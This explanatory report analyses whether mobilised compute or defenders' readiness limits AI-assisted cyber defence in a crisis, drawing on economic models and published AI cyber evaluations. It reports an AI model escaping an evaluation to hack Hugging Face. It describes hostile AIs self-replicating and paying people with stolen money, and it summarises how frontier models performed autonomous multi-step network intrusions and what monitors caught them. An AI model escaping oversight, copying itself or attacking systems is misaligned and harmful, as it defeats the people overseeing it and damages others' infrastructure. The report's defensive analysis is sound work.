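# Readiness of models, tools and staff as the limit on AI computing power redirected to defense

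## What would it mean to turn commercial AI computing power over to defenders?

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Analysts measure it in accelerator-hours or in the money that buys them. An accelerator is a chip, such as a graphics processor (GPU), built for the arithmetic that AI models need. Most compute normally goes to commercial work, such as answering chatbot users, ranking advertisements and training new models. If hostile or runaway AI systems caused a crisis, governments and companies could reassign a large share of those chips to the people trying to stop the attack. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recounts an attack of this kind in July 2026, when an AI model broke out of an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

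Compute that changes hands in this way is called mobilized compute. Even after a smooth handover, how much defenders achieve on the first day depends on their readiness. Readiness means having models, tools, data and people that can start useful defensive work without anyone first having to build, license, approve or train them. Ramp-up time is the number of days between receiving the compute and producing the first useful defensive result. A prepared team might need hours, while a team that must first negotiate access to a model, write its software and find analysts could easily still be doing so when the crisis ends.

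### Who holds the chips, and why that may favor defenders

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* compares different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents. It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform by that of Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator, and multiplies by the number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that, on this scale, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The unit is crude because a chip's real usefulness varies with the job.

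Many of the companies that use the chips do not own them. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, rent nearly all of theirs from cloud providers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI and 1.2 million for Anthropic in December 2025, with wide ranges around both. One million would be enough for a lab to do dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time. Epoch AI also notes that a lot of the world's AI compute is used by others outside the leading labs. The big chip owners rent to other customers and use chips for their own products, such as advertising recommendations. A government looking for capacity could draw on any of this computing power.

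The argument for giving defenders commercial AI computing power is that it would help offset the legal limits they work under. A hostile AI can copy itself onto any server it breaks into and hire people with stolen money. A defensive AI answers to a person or company that the courts can hold liable, so it generally needs an owner's permission before it touches that owner's machines. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, an essay on whether aligned AI could stop a hostile one, calls this a potentially major disadvantage, but weighs it against the things that only a lawful actor can get openly: money, staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. Lawful actors can also openly get most of the world's accelerators, which would give defenders far more machines than a hostile AI has.

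There is also a theoretical reason to think that sheer quantity helps the defense. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modeled what happens when attacker and defender both increase their spending. At low levels the attacker gains more, because it can concentrate on whatever the defender has left uncovered, but at high levels few gaps remain and the defender gains more. For example, a wall along a whole border is worth much more than twice as much as a wall along half of it, because an attacker can simply walk around the half. They found the same pattern in a simple model of the search for undiscovered software flaws. Large amounts of redirected computing power might therefore push defenders past the point where further investment favors them. However, the model treats investment as one quantity, so it does not settle whether chips alone count as investment.

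Other writers attribute the advantage to the nature of the work. An article in Lawfare argues that offense in cyberspace depends on deception and defense on detection, and that automation helps detection more. The think tank CNAS (2025) judged that AI had on balance helped defenders so far, but warned policymakers not to assume this will last. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, attaches two conditions, neither of which concerns the number of chips: AI must do the defensive tasks reliably, and defenders must keep up with a faster stream of newly discovered flaws.

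Holding most of the chips helps defenders less when attackers need very few, as they do for some kinds of harm. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, estimated the compute needed for disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns, basing their size on past cases. Ten V100 chips, an older Nvidia model, would cover even the upper estimates for every campaign he studied, and a buyer could get them on eBay for thousands of dollars. He assumed that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough, which he concedes nobody has fully proven. These campaigns also consist largely of producing persuasive text, images and sound in bulk. Breaking into a well-defended network is harder and may require a much better model and more compute to run it.

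### Four kinds of defensive work and what each needs first

Defenders could use mobilized compute for at least four kinds of work, each with its own prerequisites for producing results.

| Work | Model | Harness | Data and access | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and fixing software flaws | Able to combine small bugs and prove that an attacker could use them | Splits the search into narrow tasks, checks findings, removes duplicates | Source code, a working build, tests | Reviewers, maintainers, engineers who deploy fixes |
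| Sorting alarms and logs | Able to separate real signals from daily noise | Feeds alerts to the model and correlates its verdicts | Security records that the organization already collects | A responder on call |
| Tracing an intrusion | Willing to read real attack commands, ideally on the defender's own machines | Runs agents over the full log and assembles a timeline | A complete record of the attacker's actions | Investigators, and someone with authority to shut systems down |
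| Research into countermeasures | Strong at the field in question, perhaps with extra training on defensive tasks | Tests each candidate and returns the result | A realistic copy of the system under threat | Researchers, and operators who know the real system |

A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, splits up the task and checks the results. Its importance is clearest in the search for software flaws, which Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes in unusual detail. Cloudflare runs network infrastructure for millions of websites and applications. Project Glasswing is a program through which the AI developer Anthropic gave selected organizations Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, before any public release. Cloudflare's engineers had started a year earlier by asking a general-purpose coding agent to find vulnerabilities in a body of code.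 The agent produced findings, but one session on a hundred thousand lines of code usefully covered perhaps a tenth of a percent of what an attacker might target before the model's working memory filled up.

Running more copies of that session would have been a poor use of extra chips, because the models drift back toward the types of attack that have already worked for them. Cloudflare instead built a harness with eight stages. The first agents map the code and write a list of narrow tasks. About fifty "hunters" then work in parallel, each looking for one type of flaw in one place, and each can compile and run code to prove the flaw exists. A separate agent tries to disprove every finding. Later stages send thinly covered areas back for another pass, merge duplicates, and trace whether an outsider's input could reach the flaw. The last two turn reachable flaws into new tasks and write the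 reports. Running fifty hunters in parallel, or five thousand, is a sensible use of accelerator-hours only after someone has built all this.

Defenders need data as well as computing power. An agent that must prove a flaw by triggering it needs the source code and the means to build the program. The tracing stage needs an index that links each shared library to every program that uses it. A company has these for its own software, but an outside team with donated compute may start with none of them.

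Defenders also need people to triage, which means checking whether a reported flaw or alarm is real and how serious it is. For flaws in open-source software (code that anyone may use and inspect), Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a process in which Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces each flaw, reassesses its severity, looks for an existing fix and writes a report for the volunteers who maintain the program. Somebody then has to write and test the fix. When Cloudflare let the model write its own patches, a few fixed the original bug but quietly broke other code that depended on it. A cyber reasoning system finds, proves and fixes flaws without human help, and Cloudflare's account suggests that fixing is the hardest of these steps to automate.

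Sorting alarms is a more continuous job. Large organizations generate far more security records than staff can read, and a language model can do the first round of sorting. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a case in which a model sorted security records and the correlation of several signals exposed the intruder. This work requires a pipeline that is already running and records that the organization chose to keep. Compute added later cannot analyze logs that were never stored.

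After an alarm, defenders have to trace the intrusion. At Hugging Face, analysis agents went through more than 17,000 recorded events to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. Extra computing power seems well suited to this work because the log can be divided among many agents, but the log consists of attack commands, which many commercial models refuse to process because of their guardrails, the safeguards that make a model or its provider turn down requests that look dangerous. An open-weight model, whose parameters are public so that anyone with enough hardware can run it, avoids the provider's guardrails and lets defenders keep stolen passwords in-house, but someone has to have chosen and tested it beforehand.

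Someone must also have the authority to act on what the tracing finds. A commentary on the same incident from SANS, a security training organization, recommends naming human owners for AI agents and granting shutdown authority in advance. It also warns that an AI attacker can unintentionally fabricate evidence in bulk, so rebuilding machines from clean copies may be wiser than reconstructing a partly hallucinated attack path. In that situation, more compute for forensics would help little.

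Research into countermeasures is the broadest of the four and the slowest to start. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) propose that national laboratories supply digital twins, which are software replicas of the control systems behind a power grid or water plant, so that developers can test defensive tools without endangering the real systems. Operators would then report what fails in practice, and AI companies would supply models and compute for each new round of improvement. UPGRADE, an American program for hospitals, is already spending more than $40 million on automated tools to find and patch flaws, and one of its teams is building hospital-scale twins. Compute speeds up the rounds of improvement but helps much less with building the first twin, which depends on people who know how the hospital's equipment behaves.

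### The claim and its three rivals

These lists suggest the testable claim that raw compute helps quickly only those who are already prepared. Ee and Kraprayoon come close to it when they write that "access to cyber-capable models and API credits" (prepaid use of a company's models) is not enough. They expect the head start to go to waste without a choice of whom to help first, tools that fit the defender's systems, and people to install them. They worry most about hospitals, utilities and ports. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders (2025)* calls such places "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, staff their security teams poorly and struggle to follow best practice. If the claim holds, giving a water utility ten thousand GPUs in the middle of an attack would barely help it that week.

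The sharpest disagreement comes from those who think the amount of compute decides the outcome. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Breunig, 2026) argues that securing a system now means using more tokens to find its flaws than attackers will. A token is a unit of text, about a short word, that developers use to measure and price a model's work. Breunig says human input limits how fast people can write software, while money limits how well they can harden it afterwards. If he is right, defenders should get as many chips as possible first and deal with models, tools and staff later. The programmer who blogs as antirez replied that a weak model will never find certain bugs however long it runs, and that the advantage will come from better models and faster access to them. That reply is also an argument about readiness, since it depends on whether defenders have access to the best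 model when the crisis begins.

A second rival explanation is that the limit is remediation capacity, the rate at which people and systems can verify problems, fix them and deploy the fixes. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that progress on software security had once depended on how quickly people could find flaws, and that it now depends on how quickly they can verify, disclose and patch them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* later repeated the point. Low remediation capacity is easy to confuse with a lack of readiness because both involve a shortage of people, but poor readiness delays the first useful result, while low remediation capacity delays only the results that come after the first ones. A defender could have the model, the harness and the data in place and still gain nothing from doubled compute, because the new findings would wait behind earlier ones that had not yet been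 fixed.

The third rival view is that preparation matters but need not come beforehand. If AI agents can write the harness, collect the data and do the work of missing analysts, then compute can produce readiness, and the two become harder to separate. Cloudflare's experience gives this some support, because its engineers asked Mythos Preview to help build and improve the harness. Anthropic also now gives qualifying security teams the harness and instructions that its partners developed, so a newcomer need not start from nothing. But Cloudflare already had harnesses to improve, and staff who had learned from a year of attempts what a good one should do. Ee and Kraprayoon doubt that a regulated hospital could become able to supervise a new tool overnight, whatever the tool can do.

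All four positions are about the binding constraint, the one input that would raise output now if there were more of it, when more of the others would not. Deciding between the positions requires both a formal test of how much one more unit of each input would add to output and cases in which someone actually had the compute.

Most of those cases come from software security, for reasons that affect how far they generalize. The field is entirely digital, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance (2025)* notes the tight feedback loop between training an AI and using it there. A program that demonstrates a flaw either works or fails, often within minutes, so a defender can turn compute into checked results faster than in almost any other field. Countermeasures to an engineered disease would have to go through laboratories and factories before reaching patients. If a lack of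 preparation limits what compute can do in software security, it would probably limit it more in defending against such a disease.

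## How can one tell whether chips or preparation is the limit?

An input is the limit if one more unit of it would increase output, and a scarce input may not meet that test. A hospital with four GPUs has few chips, but if nobody there has permission to run a scanning tool on the patient-record system, adding a fifth GPU will not help find flaws in it.

### Where the test comes from

Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, worked out the idea for developing countries whose governments could push through only a few reforms at a time. They treat each distortion in an economy as a constraint with a multiplier, which is the gain in welfare from easing that constraint slightly. They advise starting with the distortion that has the largest multiplier, which may not be the largest distortion. For example, abolishing a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing would do almost nothing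 if firms have no projects worth borrowing for.

Brazil and El Salvador illustrate the difference. Both saved little, and their workers had few years of schooling even by Latin American standards. In Brazil, real overnight interest rates passed 30 percent in 1998 and investment still exceeded domestic saving, which suggests that firms would have used more savings if they had been available. In El Salvador, interest rates were among the lowest in the region, and a surge in money sent home by emigrants did not raise investment. Brazil's returns to education were about the highest in Latin America, while El Salvador's were below average. Hausmann and his co-authors concluded that a shortage of savings held back Brazil and that El Salvador lacked profitable investments.

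The limit can also change. The Dominican Republic grew quickly for more than a decade after modest reforms, until a banking crisis in 2002. Hausmann and colleagues think growth itself made the country's weak institutions a bigger problem, until they became the limit on further growth. Likewise, defenders who remove one limit will probably run into another.

*Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) gives four signs of a binding constraint. The scarce input is expensive. Output changes when the supply of that input changes. People make an effort to get around the shortage, as Cloudflare did when it built its own harness. Activities that need little of the input do well, while those that need a lot of it struggle. If human checking were the limit on defense, one would expect automated alarm-sorting to do well while the repair of software flaws fell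 behind.

Price is a poor sign of whether chips are the limit in a crisis, because mobilized compute may be free to its users. One would have to estimate how much less defenders would accomplish with a thousand fewer chips. If a team ends an operation with part of its computing budget unused, chips were probably not its limit.

Santos and Hani also distinguish a shortage of skilled people from rules, such as professional licensing, that prevent employers from using the skilled people who exist. The two problems need different remedies. For example, a country may have plenty of good security engineers but none with permission to log in to the power company's network. A standing access agreement would help that company, but training more engineers would not.

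### Amdahl's law

In a paper for IBM, Amdahl (1967) argued against building computers out of many parallel processors. About 40 percent of the instructions in ordinary computing jobs managed data, and these seemed to have to run in sequence. He thought a specialized machine might halve this share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. He concluded that throughput could reach at most five to seven times that of a single processor, however many processors handled the rest.

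The paper contains no equations. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, gives the usual formula. Let s be the share of a job that must run in sequence, p the share that can run in parallel (so that s + p = 1), and N the number of processors. Then:

speedup = 1 / (s + p/N)

As N grows, p/N shrinks toward zero and the speedup approaches 1/s. Suppose tracing an intrusion takes 80 hours of log analysis on one machine plus 20 hours of decisions that people must make one after another. Ten machines cut the total from 100 hours to 28. A hundred machines cut it to 20.8 hours, and no number of machines gets it below 20.

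Gustafson, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, thought Amdahl was wrong to hold the problem size fixed. People with a bigger computer usually run a bigger problem in the same time, and the sequential part, such as loading the program, hardly grows. His group had measured speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 on a machine with 1,024 processors, for three physics problems with sequential shares of 0.4 to 0.8 percent. Amdahl's formula would allow only about 110 to 200 for those shares.

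His objection favors giving defenders more chips, since a team with ten times the compute could search ten times as many programs in the same week. It holds for tasks the team does only once, such as getting access to a model or installing a harness, but not for checking findings, because each new finding needs its own check, so the human work grows along with the machine work.

### An invented production line

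In this invented example, a government gives defenders 10,000 accelerators, which supply 240,000 accelerator-hours a day. Their harness uses 500 accelerator-hours for each software flaw it reports, so it reports 480 flaws a day. Forty reviewers each check three reports a day, or 120 in total. The maintainers of the affected programs can write, test and release 60 fixes a day. For simplicity, every reported flaw is real and no flaw is reported twice.

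Output is the number of fixes, and the slowest stage sets it:

fixes per day = the smallest of 480, 120 and 60 = 60

| Change | Reported per day | Checked per day | Fixed per day | Slowest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 480 | 120 | 60 | Maintainers |
| Twice the chips | 960 | 120 | 60 | Maintainers |
| Twice the reviewers | 480 | 240 | 60 | Maintainers |
| Twice the maintainers | 480 | 120 | 120 | Reviewers and maintainers, level |
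| Four times the reviewers, eight times the maintainers | 480 | 480 | 480 | All three level |

Doubling the chips or the reviewers would not add any fixes. Adding maintainers would, until they can fix 120 flaws a day, when the reviewers become a limit too. Chips become a limit once reviewers and maintainers can each handle more than 480 flaws a day, which would take more than 160 reviewers. The maintainers can use 60 reports a day, which 1,250 accelerators would supply, so the other 8,750 only lengthen the queue. After two weeks the harness would have reported 6,720 flaws. The maintainers would have fixed 840, another 840 would be waiting for a fix, and 5,040 would be waiting for review.

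Whether chips are the limit depends as much on the computing needed to find each flaw as on the number of people. If the target were well-hardened software and each flaw took 5,000 accelerator-hours to find, the same chips would find only 48 flaws a day. Maintainers would have spare time, and chips would be the limit. This happens once a flaw takes more than 4,000 accelerator-hours to find. People who expect computing power to decide the outcome are often thinking of hard targets like this, and the arithmetic supports them for those targets.

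False reports shift the limit again. If only a quarter of the original 480 reports were real, the 40 reviewers would confirm about 30 flaws a day and the maintainers would sit idle half the time. Each extra reviewer would then add three-quarters of a fix a day. A better harness that discarded false reports before anyone read them would also increase the number of fixes, without the salary or training a reviewer needs. In that case the missing preparation is software, even though the problem looks like a shortage of staff.

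A count of fixes also omits which flaws the maintainers fix. If the harness could reliably rank its reports by danger, doubling the chips would let reviewers choose the worst 120 out of 960 instead of out of 480. That could matter a lot in a crisis, even if the count stayed at 60. Without a reliable ranking, reviewers pick more or less at random, so the extra reports don't help.

### How the length of the crisis changes the answer

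The example describes a line that is already running. Suppose that a crisis lasts T days and that defenders need L days of ramp-up time before they produce anything. After that, each unit of compute produces a steady amount, a, every day. With K units of compute:

output = a × K × (T − L)

Doubling the compute gives 2 × a × K × (T − L), while removing the delay without adding compute gives a × K × T. Removing the delay is therefore better when T > 2 × (T − L), or L > T/2. This means defenders gain more from removing the delay if they would otherwise spend more than half the crisis getting ready, and more from doubling the compute if they would spend less than half.

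The table applies this to the 480 reports a day of the invented line, leaving aside for now whether anyone can check them.

| Total reports | 14-day crisis, 10-day ramp-up | 30-day crisis, 3-day ramp-up |
|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 1,920 | 12,960 |
| Compute doubled | 3,840 | 25,920 |
| Delay removed | 6,720 | 14,400 |

Preparation helps far more than extra chips in the 14-day crisis, but chips help more in the 30-day crisis. Smaller improvements follow the same pattern. Saving one day of ramp-up is worth 25 percent more compute in the short crisis and less than 4 percent more in the long one. If ramp-up (L) lasts as long as the crisis (T), output is zero with any number of chips.

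Doubling may be too small an increase to use for comparison, however, because a water utility that normally has almost no accelerators could receive a thousand times as many. When compute rises by a factor of m, removing the ramp-up delay L helps more than the extra compute only if L exceeds T × (1 − 1/m), where T is the length of the crisis. For a tenfold increase in a 14-day crisis, the ramp-up would have to take more than 12.6 days. On this formula alone, a very large increase in compute helps more than preparation in almost every case where the ramp-up ends before the crisis does.

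Two of the formula's assumptions overstate the importance of chips, though. It gives results equal weight whether they come on the first day or the last, but early results are worth more against a hostile AI that copies itself to more servers every day. It also assumes that output grows in proportion to compute throughout the crisis, but in the invented line this stops being true at 1,250 accelerators. Nobody knows T in advance, so a defender who plans for a month-long crisis may never start if it lasts only a week.

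*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) provides a little evidence on how often L exceeds T. The researchers listed 65 things a government might have to do in an AI crisis, such as containing a model's deployment or mobilizing institutions, and asked whether a generally competent government could do each one in the time the scenario allows without having prepared. They have rated 13 so far, and 12 of those mostly needed preparation. Existing institutions did better in the cyber and biological scenarios than in those where people lose control of an AI. These are pilot judgments by the research team, with at most two raters for each capability, and they concern government powers rather than teams with chips. They are a reason to take long ramp-ups seriously, but they don't measure how long any ramp-up takes.

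### How far compute can replace people

Taking the smallest number ignores that spare capacity at one stage can partly make up for a shortage at another. For example, defenders could use spare compute to run a second agent that reproduces each flaw and drafts a summary, so that a reviewer gets through six reports a day instead of three.

Economists describe such partial replacement with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. In the version that Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use for AI research, K is compute, H is human work, and γ is a weight between 0 and 1:

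output = [γ × K^r + (1 − γ) × H^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity, σ (sigma), measures how readily users swap one input for the other. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, an organization that minimizes its costs will use about σ percent more compute per worker. At σ = 0 no swapping is possible, and output depends only on the scarcer input, as in the invented line. Below 1 the inputs are complements, and a fixed staff limits output no matter how much compute is added. Above 1 they are substitutes, and enough compute can make up for missing people. At 1 output has no limit, but each doubling of compute raises it by the same modest percentage.

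*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) explains the difference by doubling the technology's efficiency at σ = 0.5 and σ = 5, with equal weights. The table covers these two cases and two others, starting from one unit of each input and holding human work fixed.

| σ | Output with twice the compute | Output with ten times the compute | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
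| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | None |
| 5 | 1.48 | 5.05 | None |

The three lower rows are hard to tell apart after a doubling of compute but differ greatly after a tenfold increase. A trial that doubles a team's usual compute would therefore reveal little about the effect of a hundredfold increase, the one that matters for mobilization. The row for 0.5 is also Amdahl's law in another form. With H held at one, the formula becomes 1 / (γ/K + (1 − γ)), where 1 − γ corresponds to the sequential share.

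Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research from the choices of four developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and for each they compared research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of computing. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers, and companies used far more of it per person. This gave an estimate of 2.58, meaning that compute substitutes for people quite easily.

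They then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, which keep growing. On this measure, the price of an experiment had risen faster than wages, and the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra research labor is useless without more compute for experiments. The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as a unit of compute.

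Even the first version's estimate depends on how the researchers calculate the price of compute. It is 1.49 for the years since 2020, but 0.89 with another method. Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but an estimate below 1 points to complements, although 0.89 is too close to 1 to be sure. Their measure of research compute is also a guess, based on one news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. They assumed that every company in every year spent a third as much on research compute as on training. Both estimates could be badly wrong if the true share varied, though a constant share other than a third would do no harm.

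Later work has not settled the question. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), who include Whitfill and Wu themselves, call the earlier findings inconclusive. They also cite an estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute went to final training runs in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the one-third assumption. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, also find the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about the largest models, but researchers can already extrapolate from very small ones to some extent and may get better at it.

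How much of this applies to defense depends on what the chips are used for. Whitfill and Wu measured compute for experiments, but defenders would mostly use inference compute, which runs AI agents that do the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the two as separate inputs. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much inference compute AI companies use in research. They point out that when inference compute grows much faster than the human workforce, each extra unit is worth less as long as some tasks still need people.

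Some defensive work is probably closer to the estimate of 2.58, and some to the estimate near zero. An agent working alone can test a single function for a flaw with little compute, so more compute means more tests. A patch for a power grid's control system may need a trial on a replica of the whole system, so the number of replicas could be the limit.

*Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites an estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor in the United States is 0.5 to 0.7, with the caveat that it does not cover AI. If compute behaved like other capital and had equal weight with staff, no amount of it would raise a fixed team's output more than about two to five times. The limit could well be lower in a crisis, because companies adjust their mix of machines and people over years, while a response team has days.

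The elasticity for a whole country can also differ from that for each team within it. *AI and jobs* (2025) cites a proof by the economist Houthakker that many producers, each with no room for substitution, can add up to an economy where σ equals 1, because they have different bottlenecks. If a government spreads chips over a thousand security teams, some will have spare reviewers and maintainers and will use the chips at once. National output would rise smoothly with compute even though most teams gained nothing, so a government would do better to find out which teams are short of chips before sending any.

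### Readiness and remediation capacity

The two limits that involve people enter the arithmetic in different places. Readiness determines L, and remediation capacity sets the daily rate once work has started. In the invented line, where maintainers fix 60 flaws a day:

total fixes = 60 × (T − L)

| Total fixes | 14-day crisis, 10-day ramp-up | 30-day crisis, 3-day ramp-up |
|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 240 | 1,620 |
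| Chips doubled | 240 | 1,620 |
| Delay removed | 840 | 1,800 |
| Maintainers doubled | 480 | 3,240 |

Extra chips now make no difference in either crisis, even the 30-day one, where they helped by far the most when the measure was reports. The T/2 rule still holds, but it now applies to the choice between readiness and maintainers. The delay is the bigger problem in the short crisis, while the shortage of maintainers is the bigger problem in the long one.

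A chart of completed fixes over time could distinguish a lack of readiness from low remediation capacity. A lack of readiness appears as a flat stretch at the start, while low remediation capacity appears as a shallow slope afterwards, usually with a growing queue of checked but unfixed flaws like the one open-source maintainers faced in 2026. A chart of reported flaws would hide low remediation capacity, because reports keep rising even when fixes are slow.

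Reviewers can count toward either limit. Remediation capacity includes how many reviewers a defender has and how many reports each can check in a day. Readiness includes whether those reviewers have accounts, legal permission and a working copy of the software on the first morning. A government can arrange the accounts and permissions months ahead at little cost. Reviewers' working days cannot be saved up, so raising the daily rate means keeping more people on call or giving them better tools.

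## Why do some hold that computing power itself decides?

In the invented production line, chips became the limit once each flaw took thousands of accelerator-hours to find. Some writers expect the same of most security work, because models seem to keep finding flaws as long as someone pays for the search. If they are right, most of the help defenders need is a large number of chips.

Breunig gave this view its best-known form in April 2026, when he compared security to proof of work, the method some cryptocurrencies use to decide who adds the next batch of transactions to the record. Computers race to guess a number that passes an arbitrary test, and those that make more guesses win more often. Breunig thinks the search for exploits, which are working attacks on a software flaw, is becoming the same kind of contest. Each run of a model has a chance of finding an exploit, so a defender has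 to keep running models for longer than the attackers do.

Breunig expects developers to add a hardening phase to their work. Agents already write and review code, and in this phase they would attack the finished program until the budget ran out. He thinks money is the only limit on this phase. He also argued that cheaper tokens would not end the race between attackers and defenders, since attackers can buy them too. How much a defender must spend depends on how much an exploit is worth to attackers.

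This last step assumes that attackers weigh cost against profit. A hostile AI might attack regardless of cost, but it would probably have far fewer chips than lawful actors. Breunig's argument therefore implies that, in a crisis, redirecting computing power to defense would give defenders a decisive lead.

Breunig's argument also suggests a way around unprepared organizations. Many companies build on the same open-source libraries, so when one of them uses tokens to harden a library, all the others are protected too. According to Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison made the same point on the same day. A government with thousands of chips could harden those libraries without first sending anyone to a hospital or a water utility. Breunig concedes that attackers will also devote more tokens to popular libraries.

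### The simulated network

Breunig took his evidence from *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published the day before his essay by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. The test that interested him, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about twenty machines. The model starts on an ordinary user's machine without any passwords and has to explore the network, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and finally copy out an internal database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

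Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It was still making progress when it reached the token limit, and AISI expected it to get further with a larger token budget.

Later results strengthened the finding. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) covers a newer version of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Crosley compiled the results for July.

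| Month (2026) | Model | Attempts that finished, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | 3 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 |
| July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | 0 |
| July | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1 |

The newer Mythos Preview also finished a second simulation, an attack on a power plant, in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI has measured the effect of tokens more directly in two other studies. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 at different token budgets. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased progress by up to 59 percent and required no special skill from the person running the model. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes joint work with Irregular, a company that tests models for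 security risks, found that recent models made good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than evaluators usually allow. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Breunig wrote that no model given the full budget showed signs of diminishing returns, but the AISI data support a weaker claim. Success rises roughly with the logarithm of the tokens, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points but takes twice as many additional tokens as the doubling before it. AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. That is a little over 5 points per doubling, so a hundredfold increase in tokens would add about 36 points. This improvement would be useful to a crisis team, but it is much less than a hundredfold increase in output.

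Defenders can get more from their chips by spreading them over many attempts. AISI and Irregular calculated the cost per success, which is the price of all attempts divided by the number that worked. This cost falls at first as the budget for each attempt grows, because very short attempts almost never succeed. It then rises because the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts in which the model has already made a fatal mistake, so starting a new attempt becomes cheaper.

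AISI also cites results from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, suggesting that success may not keep rising this way for all software engineering tasks. Writing a fix is software engineering, so extra tokens may help less with repair than with attack.

### What an attempt costs

Breunig estimated that each attempt by Mythos Preview cost $12,500. He multiplied the budget of 100 million tokens by $125 per million, the price of tokens the model writes. Tokens it reads cost $25 per million, as Crosley points out, so $12,500 is an upper limit.

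AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, reports that comparable runs actually cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although none of these models finished the attack. Mythos Preview's list price was five times that of Opus, so Crosley estimates that each attempt with it cost a few hundred dollars. The same method gives about $170 for Mythos 5, a later model that Anthropic sells at twice the price of Opus.

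Breunig's argument still holds after this correction, since it depends on who spends more and the price applies to both sides. His claim that money limits hardening looks weaker, though. Zvi reports in *Claude Mythos #2* that Anthropic promised defenders $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview. That would pay for 8,000 attempts on the scale of AISI's test at $12,500 each, or about 235,000 at $425 each, and someone would have to read the results of all of them.

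### Why success in attack may not carry over to defense

AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore says only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it is inside them. The designers had also built in a route to the database, so a model given more tokens was searching for something certain to exist, whereas well-hardened software may have little left to find.

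AISI came closer to real conditions when it attacked a staging copy of its own research platform, which had the same defenses as the live one. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that a basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the agents' activity, but a more advanced monitor, which AISI had installed beforehand, detected repeated attempts to take over credentials and unexpected network traffic. Even an attacker with a huge token budget would have had trouble staying hidden from the second system. This is one exercise on one platform, but it suggests that good monitoring reduces what an attacker can achieve with a given number of tokens.

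The simulations also measure only attack. Simbian, a security vendor, tested models on defensive work, and the best result was 4.49 percent, according to MSSP Alert's *New Simbian benchmark shows cyber defense limits of AI models*. The figure needs independent confirmation because Simbian designed the benchmark and has products to sell. If it is roughly right, extra compute would help attackers much more than it would help defenders who are trying to detect them.

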